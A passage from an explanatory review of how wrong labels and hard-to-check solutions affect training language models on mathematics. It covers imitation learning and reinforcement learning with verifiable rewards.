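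A solution with a wrong final answer can still contain mostly correct steps, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that solving difficulty matters more than label errors. He and colleagues compared solutions by GPT-4o-mini and Command-R, both of which got the final answer wrong about 90% of the time. Training on GPT-4o-mini's solutions led to a score of 44.8% on MATH, compared with 32.8% for Command-R's. People who read samples of the wrong solutions found errors in 11.7% of GPT-4o-mini's steps and 40% of Command-R's, a large difference in quality that the rate of wrong final answers didn't show.

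The study also didn't measure how hard the solutions were to check, because the researchers set the error rates themselves and no overseer judged them. Solutions to the hard problems were about twice as long as solutions to the subproblems, and the extra length may have given the model more to learn from.

The tolerance for wrong answers may also be specific to imitation, in which a model learns from every step of a solution. In reinforcement learning, a model may receive only a reward for its final answer, so there are no correct steps to make up for a wrong label. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested five improved training algorithms on mathematics problems with wrong labels, and none did better than the standard algorithm. On a hard competition test, the models trained on those labels showed signs of collapse after 400 steps, while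 a model trained on clean labels kept improving. Researchers who ran the four-cell study with imitation alone could therefore wrongly conclude that checking difficulty hardly matters for models trained by reinforcement learning.
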